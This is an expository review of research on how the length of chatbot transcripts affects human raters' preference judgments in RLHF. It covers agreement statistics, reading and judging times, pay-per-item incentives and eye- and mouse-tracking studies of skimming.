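# How Transcript Length Affects Human Preference Judgments

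## What raters compare and how the quality of their judgments is measured

A preference judgment is a person's choice of the better of two outputs from an AI model, which may be two replies to the same message or two whole conversations. Chatbot developers collect these judgments in large numbers and train their models on them, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who make the judgments are called raters or annotators, and most are paid. Before choosing, a rater may have to read a transcript, the full written record of a conversation between a user and a model. Some transcripts contain one question and its answer, while others run to many thousands of words. Researchers study whether raters take more time or start to skip text when transcripts are longer, whether they still agree with one another, and whether they rely on features they can see at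 a glance, such as tone, formatting and length.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the technique in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference judgments and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that takes a conversation and a candidate reply and returns a single number. Finally they adjust the language model so that its replies earn higher numbers. The usual link between choices and numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, set out in this form:

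$$P(A \succ B \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c,A) - r(c,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(c,A)-r(c,B))}}$$

Here *c* is the conversation so far, *A* and *B* are the two replies, and *r* is the reward model's score. Raters should choose each reply half the time if the scores are equal, and choose *A* about 73% of the time if it scores one point higher. Training searches for the scores that make the raters' choices most probable.

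The formula doesn't include how a rater arrived at a choice. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected preferences at the AI company Anthropic for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and workers could mark how strongly they preferred a reply. The researchers dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. A choice made after careful reading therefore counts as much as one made after a glance at the last two paragraphs, so if long transcripts make raters careless, their carelessness affects the scores.

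### Three comparison tasks

Lambert identifies NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the largest recent open datasets of human preferences. In these datasets, raters choose between two replies that follow the same earlier turns, called the history. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 such comparisons, each judged by three to five raters. The history averaged 3.5 turns and 2,638 characters, and each reply averaged 1,695 characters, so a rater who read everything would read about 6,000 characters, or roughly a thousand English words. Some histories were far longer than average (the standard deviation was 3,579 characters), although the researchers capped them at 2,000 words. The raters had not taken part in the conversations they judged.

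A rater can also compare two whole conversations. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, showed crowdworkers two finished dialogues side by side and asked which speaker they would prefer to talk to for a long conversation. Each dialogue had six messages per speaker, so one judgment covered 24 messages, most of them short. Lang and colleagues give the main reason for judging at this level, which is that the worth of a reply can depend on what happens later. A chatbot that asks the user for more details may look worse than one that answers at once, and turn out better when the user's next message makes a good answer possible. A rater who sees only the question cannot know. (Their own experiments used AI judges, so they show nothing about how well people cope with the reading.)

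In the remaining arrangement, the rater takes part in the conversation. Bai and colleagues had workers write a message and choose between two replies, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. Smith and colleagues ran a version with six turns per speaker.

Longer transcripts add much more reading to some of these tasks than to others. Suppose that every user message has 50 words and every reply 250. A third-party rater choosing between two final replies reads 850 words after two exchanges and 3,250 after ten. A rater comparing two whole conversations reads 1,200 words after two exchanges and 6,000 after ten. The participant has only 500 new words to read at every choice, because the rest is already familiar. That advantage presumably wears off once a conversation is long enough for the participant to forget how it began.

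There is some evidence that raters are better at telling chatbots apart when they take part in the conversation. Smith and colleagues compared a chatbot tuned on dialogue with one trained only on Reddit text, whose replies often made less sense in context. Participants choosing turn by turn preferred the tuned model in 82% of choices after the opening turn, while outside readers of whole dialogues preferred it in 70%. When the question was which speaker sounded more human, the figures were 84% and 54%. Smith and colleagues suspect that nonsense is easier to notice during a conversation than when reading it afterwards. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of participation, because participants also saw two replies to the same message side by side and readers did not. The dialogues were also short, and the models were weak by present standards.

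Lambert relays a question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote the prompt should also judge the replies. A participant who has just stated an opinion may reward the reply that flatters it. Having an outsider judge instead reduces that risk, but the outsider has to read the conversation history.

### Kinds of length

Transcript length can be measured by the number of turns, the characters in the history, or the length of the replies, and these measures don't always grow together. Between HelpSteer2-Preference and its successor, the average history grew by a quarter in turns, from 2.8 to 3.5, but nearly fourfold in characters, from 711 to 2,638. The replies grew by only 14%. A researcher who counted only turns would therefore underestimate how much the reading load increased.

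At least five quantities need separate names: the number of turns, the number of words, the length of the shared history, the length of the text being judged, and the number of items a rater judges in one session. The number of turns partly reflects how many requests and corrections the rater has to keep track of, while the number of words measures how much there is to read. The split between history and judged text matters because a rater can skip the history entirely and still make a plausible-looking choice, but this is harder to do without reading the replies.

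A rating session can include few or many items even when every transcript is short. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) asked each worker to give 18 quality ratings to each of ten movie-recommendation dialogues, 180 in total. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recommend short tasks or small chunks because fatigue adds errors when tasks are long or complex. Raters may make similar mistakes when they are tired and when they face one very long transcript, but for different reasons.

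The work of judging can also limit how long transcripts become. At every turn, participants in *AttuneBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotional intelligence in chatbots, had to tag mood shifts, answer yes-or-no questions, draft an ideal reply and compare three candidate replies. Only 38 of their 200 conversations went beyond six turns, which the paper attributes to the annotation burden. Collecting judgments turn by turn spares people the rereading, but it can leave researchers with few long conversations to study.

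### Measuring agreement

Few preference judgments have a known correct answer, so researchers usually check whether raters agree. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two raters gave the same label. Its defect is that it includes agreement by chance. Kraus and Kroll point out that two people who label two-choice items at random will agree about half the time.

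Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The term $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63% of comparisons, in a sample of about 320. If both sides picked each position half the time, chance agreement is 0.50, and

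$$\kappa = \frac{0.63 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.26$$

The two groups agreed on 63% of comparisons, which is about a quarter of the way from chance to full agreement (a kappa of about 0.25). Bai and colleagues called this agreement poor and suspected that the sample was unrepresentative. The sample came from conversations with about four comparisons each, so kappa can be low even when transcripts are short.

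Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, if one label dominates. If two raters each call 90% of items "natural", they will agree on 82% of items by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so even 85% observed agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), majority votes marked 82.1% of 421 user turns as natural, but kappa was 0.057. That low kappa partly reflects real disagreement, since individual annotators called between 11.9% and 100% of turns natural. Two-way preference choices mostly avoid the problem as long as the better reply appears equally often in each position.

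Cohen's kappa handles two raters. Large projects have many, and each sees only some of the items, which is the situation for which Kraus and Kroll recommend Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement observed among labels on the same item, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Researchers can count a small difference on a graded scale as less disagreement than a complete reversal. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level. Müller and colleagues obtained alphas between 0.14 and 0.28 across their 18 qualities, from third-party raters who read static transcripts and rated each one singly rather than choosing between two. They give no dialogue lengths, but the median worker finished all ten dialogues and 180 ratings in about 23 minutes, so the texts must have been short.

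Averaging over several raters improves reliability, the extent to which repeated or independent judgments of the same item agree. Müller and colleagues estimated the reliability of overall satisfaction ratings at 0.30 for one rater and 0.69 for the mean of about five. For ratings of how human the recommender seemed, it rose from 0.12 to 0.41. Adding raters takes more time as transcripts get longer, because each rater has to read the whole transcript.

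Published agreement figures also depend on which ratings researchers discard before calculating them. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890, which looks far better than 0.26, but they kept only the three ratings on each item that agreed best and discarded items on which even those three were far apart. If long histories caused more disagreement, this filter would have hidden part of it.

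### Agreement on the wrong thing

Validity is the extent to which a judgment tracks the quality it is supposed to measure. Raters can agree closely even when their judgments lack validity. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a project on television violence whose researchers focused so much on agreement that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category of violence as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

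Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023), in *Common Law Annotations*, deliberately produced this effect. They formed six two-person research groups, and each wrote its own guidelines for scoring single chatbot responses to a dialogue prompt on appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. Two of the groups scored batches of 50, discussed their disagreements and scored again until their average kappa passed 0.7. Agreement between these two groups still stayed below agreement within them because they had settled on different criteria, as recordings of their meetings show. For information content, one group judged how specific a response was, while the other judged how many sentences it contained and whether it was correct.

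Crowdworkers then applied the finished guidelines to 400 items. On humanlikeness, agreement (kappa) was 0.19 and 0.30 among workers who followed the same pair's guidelines, and 0.09 between workers who followed different pairs' guidelines. Agreement on appropriateness was higher, at 0.37 and 0.58 with the same guidelines and 0.37 with different ones, apparently because everyone already understood it in much the same way.

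The sentence-counting rule matters most for long transcripts. Counting sentences is quick, and two people who do it will agree. If raters with a lot to read all start to prefer the longer or tidier reply, their agreement could stay level or even rise while their judgments get worse. Bai and colleagues saw something similar with short conversations, where their workers often preferred replies with broken web links.

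A fall in agreement is also ambiguous. Kraus and Kroll separate noise, such as slips and lapses of attention, from disagreement that reflects real differences in what people value. A long conversation gives raters more chances to slip and more to disagree about in good faith, and kappa does not distinguish between the two.

### Why long and short dialogues are hard to compare

Comparing raters' performance on existing long and short dialogues does not isolate the effect of length, because the dialogues also differ in other ways. People keep going when the problem is hard or the first answers failed, and some topics need more text. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025), which concerns chatbots that look up documents before answering, notes that later turns tend to be harder for the system. Raters might therefore agree less on later turns because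 the material is harder, rather than because they have more to read.

The quality gap between the two replies can also grow or shrink as a conversation goes on. In the turn-by-turn choices that Smith and colleagues collected, the preferred model won close to half the time in the first turn or two, which were mostly greetings, and more often later on. That rise doesn't show that longer conversations make people better judges, because the gap between the replies may have widened. Bai and colleagues had workers continue from the better reply each time, so their helpfulness conversations tended to improve as they went. They also found that their reward models predicted human choices less well when both replies scored highly, partly because two good replies are hard to tell apart. Later choices in such data could therefore be harder even for a rater who remembered the whole conversation perfectly.

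Differences in agreement between the subsets of HelpSteer3-Preference can't safely be attributed to transcript length. Measured in characters, longer histories seem to go with better agreement: the coding subset has the longest histories (3,343 characters on average) and the highest weighted kappa (0.897), while the multilingual subset has the shortest (2,110) and the lowest kappa (0.857). But the multilingual subset also has the most turns (4.0 on average), so measuring length in turns could suggest that longer histories go with worse agreement. The subsets also differ in ways other than length. A different company supplied the multilingual raters, and Wang and colleagues think the multilingual prompts may have been easier, with smaller differences between the replies.

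A cleaner experiment would keep the two replies fixed and randomly assign raters to see either the full history or a shortened version. The researchers would have to cut only material that doesn't affect which reply is better. If the user said in her second message that she is allergic to nuts, a rater who never sees that message would be missing a fact that could change which reply is better.

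## How much time raters spend as transcripts grow

A rater can miss a detail such as a nut allergy if she doesn't have time to read the full history on her screen. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words per minute on average. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words per minute, and people reading English as a second language are slower.

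An average reader would need about 12 minutes to read a shared history of 2,000 words, the most that HelpSteer3-Preference allowed, and two replies of 400 words each. A reader at the slow end of the usual range would need 16 minutes, and one at the fast end a little over 9. Two separate conversations of 2,500 words each would take the average reader 21 minutes. These times exclude rereading, checking facts and making the choice.

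A rater paid for 5 minutes has time to read 1,190 words, about 42% of the first task. She could read both replies and a fifth of the history, or start at the top and run out of time before reaching the replies. Five minutes would be enough for the average comparison in HelpSteer3-Preference, which has roughly a thousand words. A time allowance based on the average item can therefore be far too short for the longest items.

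### How judging time grows with length

Much of the evidence on judging time comes from research on search engines, where people judge whether a document is relevant to a query. In 2012 Smucker and Clarke ran a user study to calibrate a measure of search quality that takes into account how long people spend on each document. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) gives the resulting estimate, which in symbols is

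$$T(l) = 0.018\,l + 7.8$$

where *T* is the time in seconds and *l* is the length of the document in words. The intercept, 7.8 seconds, is the fixed time a person needs to make a judgment, whatever the length. The slope, 0.018, is the number of seconds that each additional word adds. A 100-word document should take 9.6 seconds and a 1,000-word document 25.8 seconds.

A slope of 0.018 seconds per word works out at about 3,300 words per minute, which is 14 times Brysbaert's average. Nobody reads that fast, so the judges must have skipped most of the additional text. At 238 words per minute, 9.6 seconds is enough for 38 words of the 100-word document, and 25.8 seconds is enough for 102 words of the 1,000-word one. The share that a judge could have read keeps falling as documents get longer, towards about 7%. (The equation describes an average. Everyone might skim, or some people might read everything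 while others stop after a paragraph.)

If the same line held for a preference judgment with 2,800 words, the rater would finish in 58 seconds instead of 12 minutes. That estimate is probably too low, because a relevance judge can stop at the first sentence that answers the query, while a rater usually has to consider both replies. An obvious blunder in one reply sometimes lets the rater stop early too.

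*Hear Me Out* (Roy, Balayn and colleagues, 2023) measured judging times for much shorter texts, passages of 12 to 151 words. Of the 49 crowdworkers, 25 read the passages on screen and 24 listened to recordings. The readers' average time rose from 14.1 seconds for the shortest group of passages (25 words on average) to 21.9 seconds for the longest (140 words). The extra 115 words added about 8 seconds, although reading them at the average reading speed would take 29 seconds. Times varied widely between people, and the readers' times did not differ significantly between any two length groups.

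Length had no significant effect on the readers' accuracy, at least on texts this short. They matched the expert label on 67% of the shortest passages and 74% of the longest. The listeners, who could not skip ahead or speed up the recording, spent 45 seconds on the longest passages and were right 64% of the time, so the extra time did not measurably improve accuracy. But a 140-word passage tends to have one main point, which a reader can find quickly. A conversation in which the user makes five requests and changes her mind about two is harder to judge from a quick look.

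Two other studies cited by Roy and colleagues, one by Konstan et al. and one by Shinoda et al., found no significant correlation between judging time and document length. If judging time does stay flat as documents get longer, the time per word falls even faster than in Smucker and Clarke's model.

People reading web pages for their own purposes show a similar pattern. In *How Little Do Users Read?*, Nielsen (2008) reanalysed browsing records that Weinreich and colleagues had collected. The cleaned data contained 45,237 page views. On pages of 30 to 1,250 words, visitors stayed 4.4 seconds longer for each additional 100 words, which is enough time for an average reader to read about 17 words. Nielsen estimated that visitors have time to read at most 28% of the words on an average page, and that 20% is more likely.

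Across 117 million cellphone interactions with news articles, Pew Research Center found that people spent more time on longer articles, from 43 seconds on those of 101 to 250 words to 270 seconds on those of 5,000 words or more. At the average reading rate, 43 seconds is enough to read about 170 words, which is most of a short article, while 270 seconds is enough to read about 1,070 words, or at most 21% of a long one.

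The slopes can be put side by side by converting each into an implied reading speed, the number of additional words divided by the additional time:

| What people were doing | Text length (words) | Added time per 100 more words | Implied speed (words per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in full (Brysbaert) | various | 25.2 s | 238 |
| Judging passages on screen (Roy and colleagues) | 12–151 | 6.7 s | about 890 |
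| Visiting web pages (Nielsen) | 30–1,250 | 4.4 s | about 1,360 |
| Judging documents for relevance (Smucker and Clarke) | roughly 100–1,000 | 1.8 s | about 3,300 |

The figure for Roy and colleagues compares only the shortest and longest groups. The studies in the table also differ in task, material and participants, so the table alone doesn't establish that people skip a larger share as texts get longer. Web visitors, for instance, are free to leave. *Relevance and Effort* distinguishes search judges, who may spend substantial time on a complex document, from ordinary users, who tend to give up if they don't quickly see that it is relevant. Web logs may therefore understate how long a paid rater would stay with a transcript.

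None of these texts was a conversation, and most were shorter than the 2,800-word example. The studies suggest that time spent often rises with length, but by much less than reading the full text would require.

### Timings from chatbot evaluation

People often give a conversation many ratings after reading it once, which makes the time per rating look very short. In *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access*, Joko (2026) had crowdworkers rate 467 dialogues between people and recommendation chatbots for a dataset called CRSArena-Eval. Each rating took 8 seconds on average.

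Workers took about 8 seconds for each rating, not for a whole dialogue. They rated every chatbot reply for relevance and interestingness, then gave five ratings to the dialogue as a whole. The average dialogue had 4.8 chatbot replies, so it needed 14.6 ratings, which took about 2 minutes. Joko's figure for a full batch agrees with this, at around 40 minutes for 20 dialogues. The workers Müller and colleagues recruited were about as fast, at just under 8 seconds per rating and a little over 2 minutes per dialogue. An average reader can read about 480 words in 2 minutes, if choosing the ratings takes no time.

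Under Joko's scheme, a dialogue with *n* chatbot replies needs 2*n* + 5 ratings. One with 20 replies would need 45, which would take 6 minutes at 8 seconds each. Total time would therefore rise with the number of turns even if workers read less and less of each turn, because they would have more ratings to enter. In a preference judgment, by contrast, the rater makes one choice at the end whether the history has 200 words or 2,000, so the task itself doesn't require her to spend more time on a longer history.

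Earlier researchers had reported that workers skipped the context. Partly to address this, Joko designed the interface so that workers had to rate each turn before they could rate the dialogue. That presumably keeps them on the page for longer. However, the 8-second average pools short and long dialogues, so it can't show whether workers slowed down when there was more to read.

### Pay per item

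Joko paid £6 for each batch of 20 dialogues. That works out to £9 an hour for a worker who took the expected 40 minutes, £18 an hour for one who finished in 20 minutes, and £6 an hour for one who took an hour. If an item pays *p* and takes *t* minutes, the hourly wage is 60*p*/*t*, so workers on a fixed fee can earn more per hour only by going faster.

When raters are paid a fixed fee per comparison, longer histories give them more reason to skip reading. Suppose a developer pays £1 per comparison, assuming each takes 5 minutes. With a 2,000-word history and two 400-word replies, a rater who reads everything earns about £5 an hour. A rater who reads only the replies needs 3.4 minutes and earns almost £18 an hour. Skipping the history saves more than 8 minutes in this case, compared with 50 seconds for a 200-word history.

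Setting the fee by the number of words would be fairer to careful raters but would not remove the temptation to skip the history. At a rate that gives a full reader £12 an hour, close to the £11 that Roy and colleagues paid, a rater would earn £2.35 for the long comparison, and one who skipped the history would make £42 an hour. Paying raters for the time they spend removes the gain from rushing, but the developer then pays for slow work, including time when the rater is doing something else.

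These calculations describe an incentive, but it would take an experiment to show how far raters act on it. Some clearly try to maximise their earnings, and Joko cites earlier work on this behaviour as the reason for excluding workers with a history of poor submissions. Others may read carefully out of interest or because they fear losing future work. If a developer pays per item and sees short times on long transcripts, the fee may be part of the reason.

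### Why time is hard to interpret

Taking longer to judge can be a sign of care. Roy and colleagues describe a study by Scholer and co-workers in which people who enjoy demanding mental work spent longer on relevance judgments and agreed more with experts.

More time can also mean that the rater is struggling. In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (2023), participants without an aid took 34.4 seconds on easy questions and 41.7 seconds on hard ones. One software aid, Semantic, cut these times to 26.6 and 32.9 seconds and made participants more accurate. Another, the automatic summariser BERTSum, raised the time for hard questions to 48.9 seconds and made participants less accurate. A researcher who took more time as a sign of better judgment would have picked the wrong aid.

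A long recorded time may also mean that the rater left the room. Roy and colleagues measured the time from when the page loaded to when the participant clicked through to the next item. This method is common and practical, but it includes any time the participant spends away from the task. Long transcripts probably make the problem worse, since a rater is more likely to be interrupted during a 12-minute task than a 15-second one.

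Short rating times are also hard to interpret. A few seconds are enough for an easy choice, such as when one reply answers the question and the other is in the wrong language, however long the history is. Roy and colleagues also cite a study by Damessie and co-workers in which people judged documents faster when the topic was easier. Practice can also shorten times. *Intelligent Topic Selection for Low-Cost Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2017) gives timings from Carterette and colleagues, who varied how many documents were judged for each search topic. The median time per document was 15 seconds with 8 documents per topic and 9 seconds with 128, though it did not fall at every step. These times fit two explanations: people who know a topic well may need less time to reach the same judgment, or they may have become bored and careless. A rater who judges several turns of one conversation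 should also speed up, even if she stays careful, because she has already read the earlier part.

Time is more informative as an upper limit on how much a rater read. Someone who judges a 2,800-word comparison in one minute has almost certainly not read all of it, and at the average rate has read at most 238 words. Filters that discard judgments made in less than a minimum time rely on this reasoning. But a rater who spends 12 minutes on the page, long enough to read every word at that rate, may have read none of them. The limit also doesn't show which words were read, and a rater who took one minute may still have chosen correctly if she read the sentence where the two replies contradict each other.

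## Which parts of a long text raters read and skip

A hurried rater has to choose what to skip, and she may skip the sentence that decides the comparison. She can't know which sentences matter before she reads them, so she guesses from what she has seen so far. Psychologists have studied how people make this guess when they skim articles. More recently, researchers have tracked the mouse and eye movements of people choosing between chatbot replies.

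### A rule for when to stop reading

Reader and Payne (2007), in *Allocating Time Across Multiple Texts*, gave people four online texts about the human heart, each around 1,500 words, and 7 or 15 minutes to study them. An average reader would need 25 minutes for all four. Participants started on a text and stayed with it for as long as it seemed good enough far more often than they used sampling, Reader and Payne's term for glancing at every text and then picking the best one.

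Reader and Payne explain this behaviour with a stopping rule based on the way animals look for food. An animal feeding on a bush finds fewer berries the longer it stays, and at some point it does better by moving to another bush. In the same way, a person reading a passage keeps track of how quickly she is learning something useful. When that rate falls below a threshold, she jumps to the start of the next passage:

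$$\text{leave the passage when } \frac{dI}{dt} < \theta$$

Here *I* is the useful information gained so far, *t* is time, and *θ* is the lowest rate of gain the person will accept. Reader and Payne call this strategy satisficing. (Survey researchers use the same word for settling for a good-enough answer, which people can do even after reading every word.)

The rule is incomplete. In *Text Skimming*, Duggan and Payne (2009) acknowledge that they don't know how people measure their rate of gain or divide a text into passages. They assume that people raise the threshold when time is short and often treat a paragraph as the passage, because it usually covers one topic and its beginning is easy to spot. In a transcript, a turn would be an equally natural unit.

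Suppose a user is planning a weekend in Edinburgh, and a rater is comparing two final replies that each recommend a place to stay. The user's first message gives the dates, budget and number of guests in 60 words. The rater reads all of it because every sentence bears on the choice. The chatbot answers with 300 words about neighbourhoods, but everything after the first paragraph repeats the main point, and the rater stops reading after 90 words. The user's next message is 150 words long and opens with a complaint about a delayed train. After 40 words the rater has learned nothing about hotels, so she skips to the next turn.

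In the last sentence of that message, the user says their father can't climb stairs. One of the final replies recommends a third-floor guesthouse without a lift, and the rater chooses it because the description is detailed and friendly. She would have needed only 28 more seconds to finish the dull message, but she could measure her rate of gain only on the sentences she had read, and she found no reason in them to continue.

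The rule therefore works only if the start of a passage is a good guide to the rest. Duggan and Payne say that skimming won't help if important facts are spread evenly or at random among the passages. Magazine writers tend to put the main point first, but people typing to a chatbot probably often add a requirement as an afterthought, although none of these studies measured how often.

A rater may also lose patience as a transcript goes on. Duggan and Payne suggest that people could judge a paragraph, its section and the whole document at the same time, so that one uninteresting paragraph raises the threshold that later text must meet to be read. If raters do this, a few dull turns would make them skip more of the later ones, and a longer transcript can contain more dull turns. Duggan and Payne proposed this for further research and didn't test it.

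People adjust their reading to the task. In *Adaptive browsing*, Wilkinson, Reader and Payne (2012) gave 64 students four or eight texts about the heart, each between 1,275 and 1,672 words long. Students with 15 minutes spent a larger share of their time on the easier texts than students with at least 30 minutes did. Reader and Payne's earlier data had suggested the opposite. In another experiment, people with a more demanding learning goal shifted towards harder texts. A rater who is short of time might similarly spend longer on the plainer of two replies, though she wouldn't necessarily prefer it.

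Reader and Payne also gave people an outline of each text. Sampling then became the most common strategy, but participants learned no more than before. Adding summaries to long transcripts might therefore change how raters read them without helping them learn more.

### Skimming a 3,000-word article

Duggan and Payne tested skimming on texts about as long as a demanding transcript comparison. They adapted two *Scientific American* articles, on hypnosis (3,134 words) and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (3,252 words), and split each into 11 pages with headings. Readers had a little over five minutes per article and would have needed to read 600 words per minute to finish. Duggan and Payne describe this as enough time to read half the text, though at Brysbaert's average reading speed it is enough for about 40%.

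In Experiment 1, 32 students each skimmed one of two articles. They could open only the first or second half of the other, which they read straight through at their normal speed for the same length of time. They then judged 54 statements about the whole article as true or false. Equal numbers of these were important statements, unimportant statements and inferences. Other students had rated how important the underlying sentences were to the article's general meaning.

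Duggan and Payne scored the answers with a measure called *d′*:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

*H* is the share of true statements a student accepted, *F* is the share of false statements she accepted, and *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives a score of 0, and accepting 84% of true statements and 16% of false ones gives a score of about 2. A student can't raise her score by answering "true" to everything.

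Students remembered more of the important points after skimming the article than after reading half of it, scoring 1.67 versus 1.13. For unimportant details the scores were 0.92 and 0.86, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and skimming didn't reliably help with inferences either.

This comparison gave skimmers an advantage because the other group had seen only half of the article. In Experiment 2, with 32 new students, the comparison groups saw either the first or the second half of every paragraph, with rows of Xs covering the rest. The advantage of skimming was no longer significant for any kind of statement.

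| Experiment | What the comparison group could read | Important points: skimming / comparison | Unimportant details: skimming / comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First or second half of the article | 1.67 / 1.13 | 0.92 / 0.86 |
| 2 | First half of every paragraph | 1.42 / 1.27 | 0.85 / 0.83 |
| 2 | Second half of every paragraph | 1.42 / 1.21 | 0.85 / 0.61 |
| 3A | Half the topics, few links between pages | 1.19 / 1.22 | 0.67 / 0.76 |
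| 3B | Half the topics, more links between pages | 1.44 / 1.05 | 0.65 / 0.89 |

The table shows average *d′* scores. Only the differences for important points in Experiments 1 and 3B were statistically significant.

Duggan and Payne conclude that skimming may help mainly because people read a little from throughout the text, and less because they identify the most important passages. If so, a rater who can read only 40% of a transcript would do better to read part of every turn than to read only the first 40%.

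In Experiments 3A and 3B, Duggan and Payne arranged the pages like a website. In 3A, students had to go back up through a menu to reach another topic, and skimming gave no advantage. In 3B, students could also use direct links, and the advantage returned. The experiments used different students and were analysed separately, so the evidence that navigation caused the change is indirect. Still, a rating tool that hides earlier turns behind buttons could make skimming less effective.

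The results are less encouraging for raters who need one particular detail. The experiments counted a sentence as important if it mattered to the article's general meaning, and skimming did not reliably help with less important details. The father's trouble with stairs would probably count as unimportant by that standard, since most of the conversation is about neighbourhoods and prices, and it becomes decisive only when a reply ignores it.

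Duggan and Payne also found a general bias towards judging statements true after skimming in Experiments 1 and 3A, but not in the other two. In Experiment 1, skimmers accepted 40% of the false statements about unimportant details, while students who had read half the article accepted 32%. A rater with the same bias might accept a reply's false claim about what the user said earlier.

#### Where skimmers looked

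An eye tracker recorded where the students looked during Experiment 2, and 28 of them gave usable data. Skimmers spent more time per word on the first half of a paragraph than on the second half. They also favoured paragraphs near the top of a page and pages near the start of the article. Most opened the pages in order, and they visited about nine of the 11 pages on average.

The extra time on early pages is weaker evidence for the stopping rule than it looks, because in Experiment 1 the students who were reading half an article straight through also spent longer on its early pages. They had no reason to skip and presumably ran out of time. Running out of time doesn't so easily explain why skimmers favoured the first halves of paragraphs, since it would make them miss the last pages rather than the end of each paragraph.

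Skimmers favoured the beginnings of paragraphs, perhaps because beginnings are usually more informative in other texts, but this helped them little in this test. Duggan and Payne had put the same number of important test sentences in the first and second halves of the paragraphs, and students who saw only first halves remembered about as much as those who saw only second halves.

In *Skim reading by satisficing*, Duggan and Payne (2011) reanalysed the same eye movements and came to a more favourable view of skimming. They found that students had directed their attention to the most important information, and that this improved their memory scores. Skimmers therefore seem to be somewhat selective within the text they cover. But these students were preparing for a memory test on a well-organised article with headings, and transcripts are seldom so clearly organised.

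Skimmers don't always favour the beginning of a text. Strukelj and Niehorster (2018), in *One page of text*, showed 60 Swedish speakers single pages of 146 words with no time limit. People spent less time per word further down the page when they read normally, but spread their time more evenly when they skimmed. This analysis left out the first and last lines, which differed greatly from the rest. When skimming, people answered about 0.7 fewer of the five comprehension questions correctly.

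A person skimming 146 words without a deadline can move faster through all of them, so she may never need to abandon a passage. The Swedish texts were about a twentieth as long as Duggan and Payne's articles, but the instructions and time limits also differed, so length may not explain the different results.

### What raters read when choosing between replies

The most detailed record of raters' reading is PreferRead, a dataset that de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) present in *Tracing How Annotators Think*. They took 1,000 comparisons from the helpfulness data collected by Bai and colleagues and recruited 300 crowdworkers to judge ten each, so that three people judged every comparison. The text was blurred, and raters had to move the mouse over it to reveal a few words at a time, which let the researchers record which words each rater uncovered and for how long.

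A word counted as covered if the cursor rested on it for at least 160 milliseconds. Word coverage averaged 55% for the replies and 59% for the prompt, which included any earlier turns.

Strukelj and Niehorster cite earlier research in which proficient readers of English skipped about a third of words, mostly short ones such as "of" and "the", and still followed the text. Careful reading might therefore give a coverage of around two thirds, so PreferRead's coverage of 0.55 doesn't mean that raters ignored 45% of the content. Mouse and eye measurements aren't strictly comparable, but the raters seem to have read much of the text and skipped some of it.

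Raters rarely skipped words near the beginning of a reply, apart from the "Assistant:" label, and skipped more as the reply went on. The increase was steeper in the replies they rejected, where they skipped 21.7 words on average, compared with 15.6 in the replies they chose. These counts must be based on a stricter definition of skipping than word coverage is, since skipping 45% of an average 130-word reply would mean skipping about 59 words.

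De Langis and colleagues suggest that raters often recognise the worse reply early and stop reading it. We would expect this from the stopping rule, but the data also fit other explanations. A rater who stops early may reject a reply because they missed its best part. Raters also went back to the replies they chose more often than to those they rejected, and may have read words on the second visit that they had missed on the first.

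In 54% of trials, raters returned to a section they had already left. They went back to their chosen reply in 38% of cases, to the rejected reply in 25%, and to the prompt in 26%. Among raters who reread anything, 74% returned to their chosen reply last, perhaps to confirm the decision. How similar the two replies were did not affect how often raters went back.

#### Reading and agreement

Raters in PreferRead often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25, and their choices matched the original label 59% of the time, slightly below the 63% agreement that Bai and colleagues had reported. The researchers compared pairs of raters who agreed on an item with pairs who did not:

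- Rereading was more common among raters who agreed.
- Looping, which means going back and forth between the two replies, was more common among raters who disagreed. It happened in about 18% of cases overall.
- Raters who disagreed were slower, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315.
- Word coverage was almost the same, at 0.58 for raters who agreed and 0.57 for those who disagreed.

A rater who goes back once to reread the favoured reply seems to be checking it, but looping repeatedly between replies suggests that the rater can't decide. Close comparisons probably cause switching, slow reading and disagreement. If so, telling raters to read faster or stop switching would not make them agree.

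De Langis and colleagues take the coverage result as a sign that skimming doesn't necessarily harm annotation quality. But two raters who both skip the paragraph with a serious error can agree and still be wrong. The researchers also warn that raters could overlook relevant information, and suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of replies.

#### How far the result carries

The texts in PreferRead were short. A comparison averaged 356 words including both replies, and none had more than 825. The prompts averaged 84 words, while the histories in HelpSteer3-Preference average about 440. The researchers left out the longest tenth of the original items and balanced the rest so that each participant's ten items averaged 300 to 350 words. These choices made the task fair to participants but removed much of the variation that a study of length would need.

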